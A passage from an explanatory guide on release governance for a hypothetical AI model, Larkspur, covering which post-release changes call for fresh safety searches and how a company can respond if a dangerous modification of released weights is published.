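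A late search is useful only if it can change the decision. The team won't have time for another 20-day test on day 36, so it should agree in advance which findings would delay the release. One reasonable rule is to delay releasing the weights if a new paper describes an affordable attack that defeats a safeguard Larkspur depends on. The team could handle a milder problem with a quick test or a warning to users.

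After release, the saved searches should keep running, and some changes call for a new one.

| Change | What to search or reconsider |
|---|---|
| New tools, longer memory or a new scaffold | Research on what the addition lets a system do, and how it combines with existing rows |
| Access expands from chat to fine-tuning, or to downloadable weights | Every row the team excluded because users lacked the necessary access |
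| More training, including unlearning | Research on the new training method and on ways to reverse it |
| A new compressed or merged version | Research on that exact method and on the models used to make it |
| Researchers discover a new kind of effect | The whole search, with the new vocabulary added |

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) similarly calls for a new round of governance when an update significantly expands what a model can do. The team doesn't need to repeat all its work each time. If Larkspur gets a web browser, the team doesn't need to reread the papers on compression, but it should reconsider any pair that includes browsing.

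### If the discovery comes after release

Suppose someone publishes a cheap and dangerous modification of Larkspur three months after release. If the company hosts the model, it can suspend fine-tuning or disconnect the relevant tool the same day and restore it after a fix. It can also search its logs for earlier attempts and contact or block the customers responsible. Casper and colleagues point out that companies generally can't monitor downloaded models centrally, so the company won't have logs from people running their own copies.

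If users have already downloaded the weights, the company can publish a corrected version and explain why they should switch. It can also ask hosting sites to remove the most dangerous modified copies, and Partnership on AI suggests that these sites establish a process for handling reports of such copies. The company can also warn people who can reduce the harm in other ways, such as software makers who could fix a flaw that the modified model exploits.

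These measures mainly help people who want a safe model. If 50,000 people have downloaded Larkspur and 80% install the corrected version, 10,000 still have the old one. Any attackers are probably among them, since they have no reason to update.
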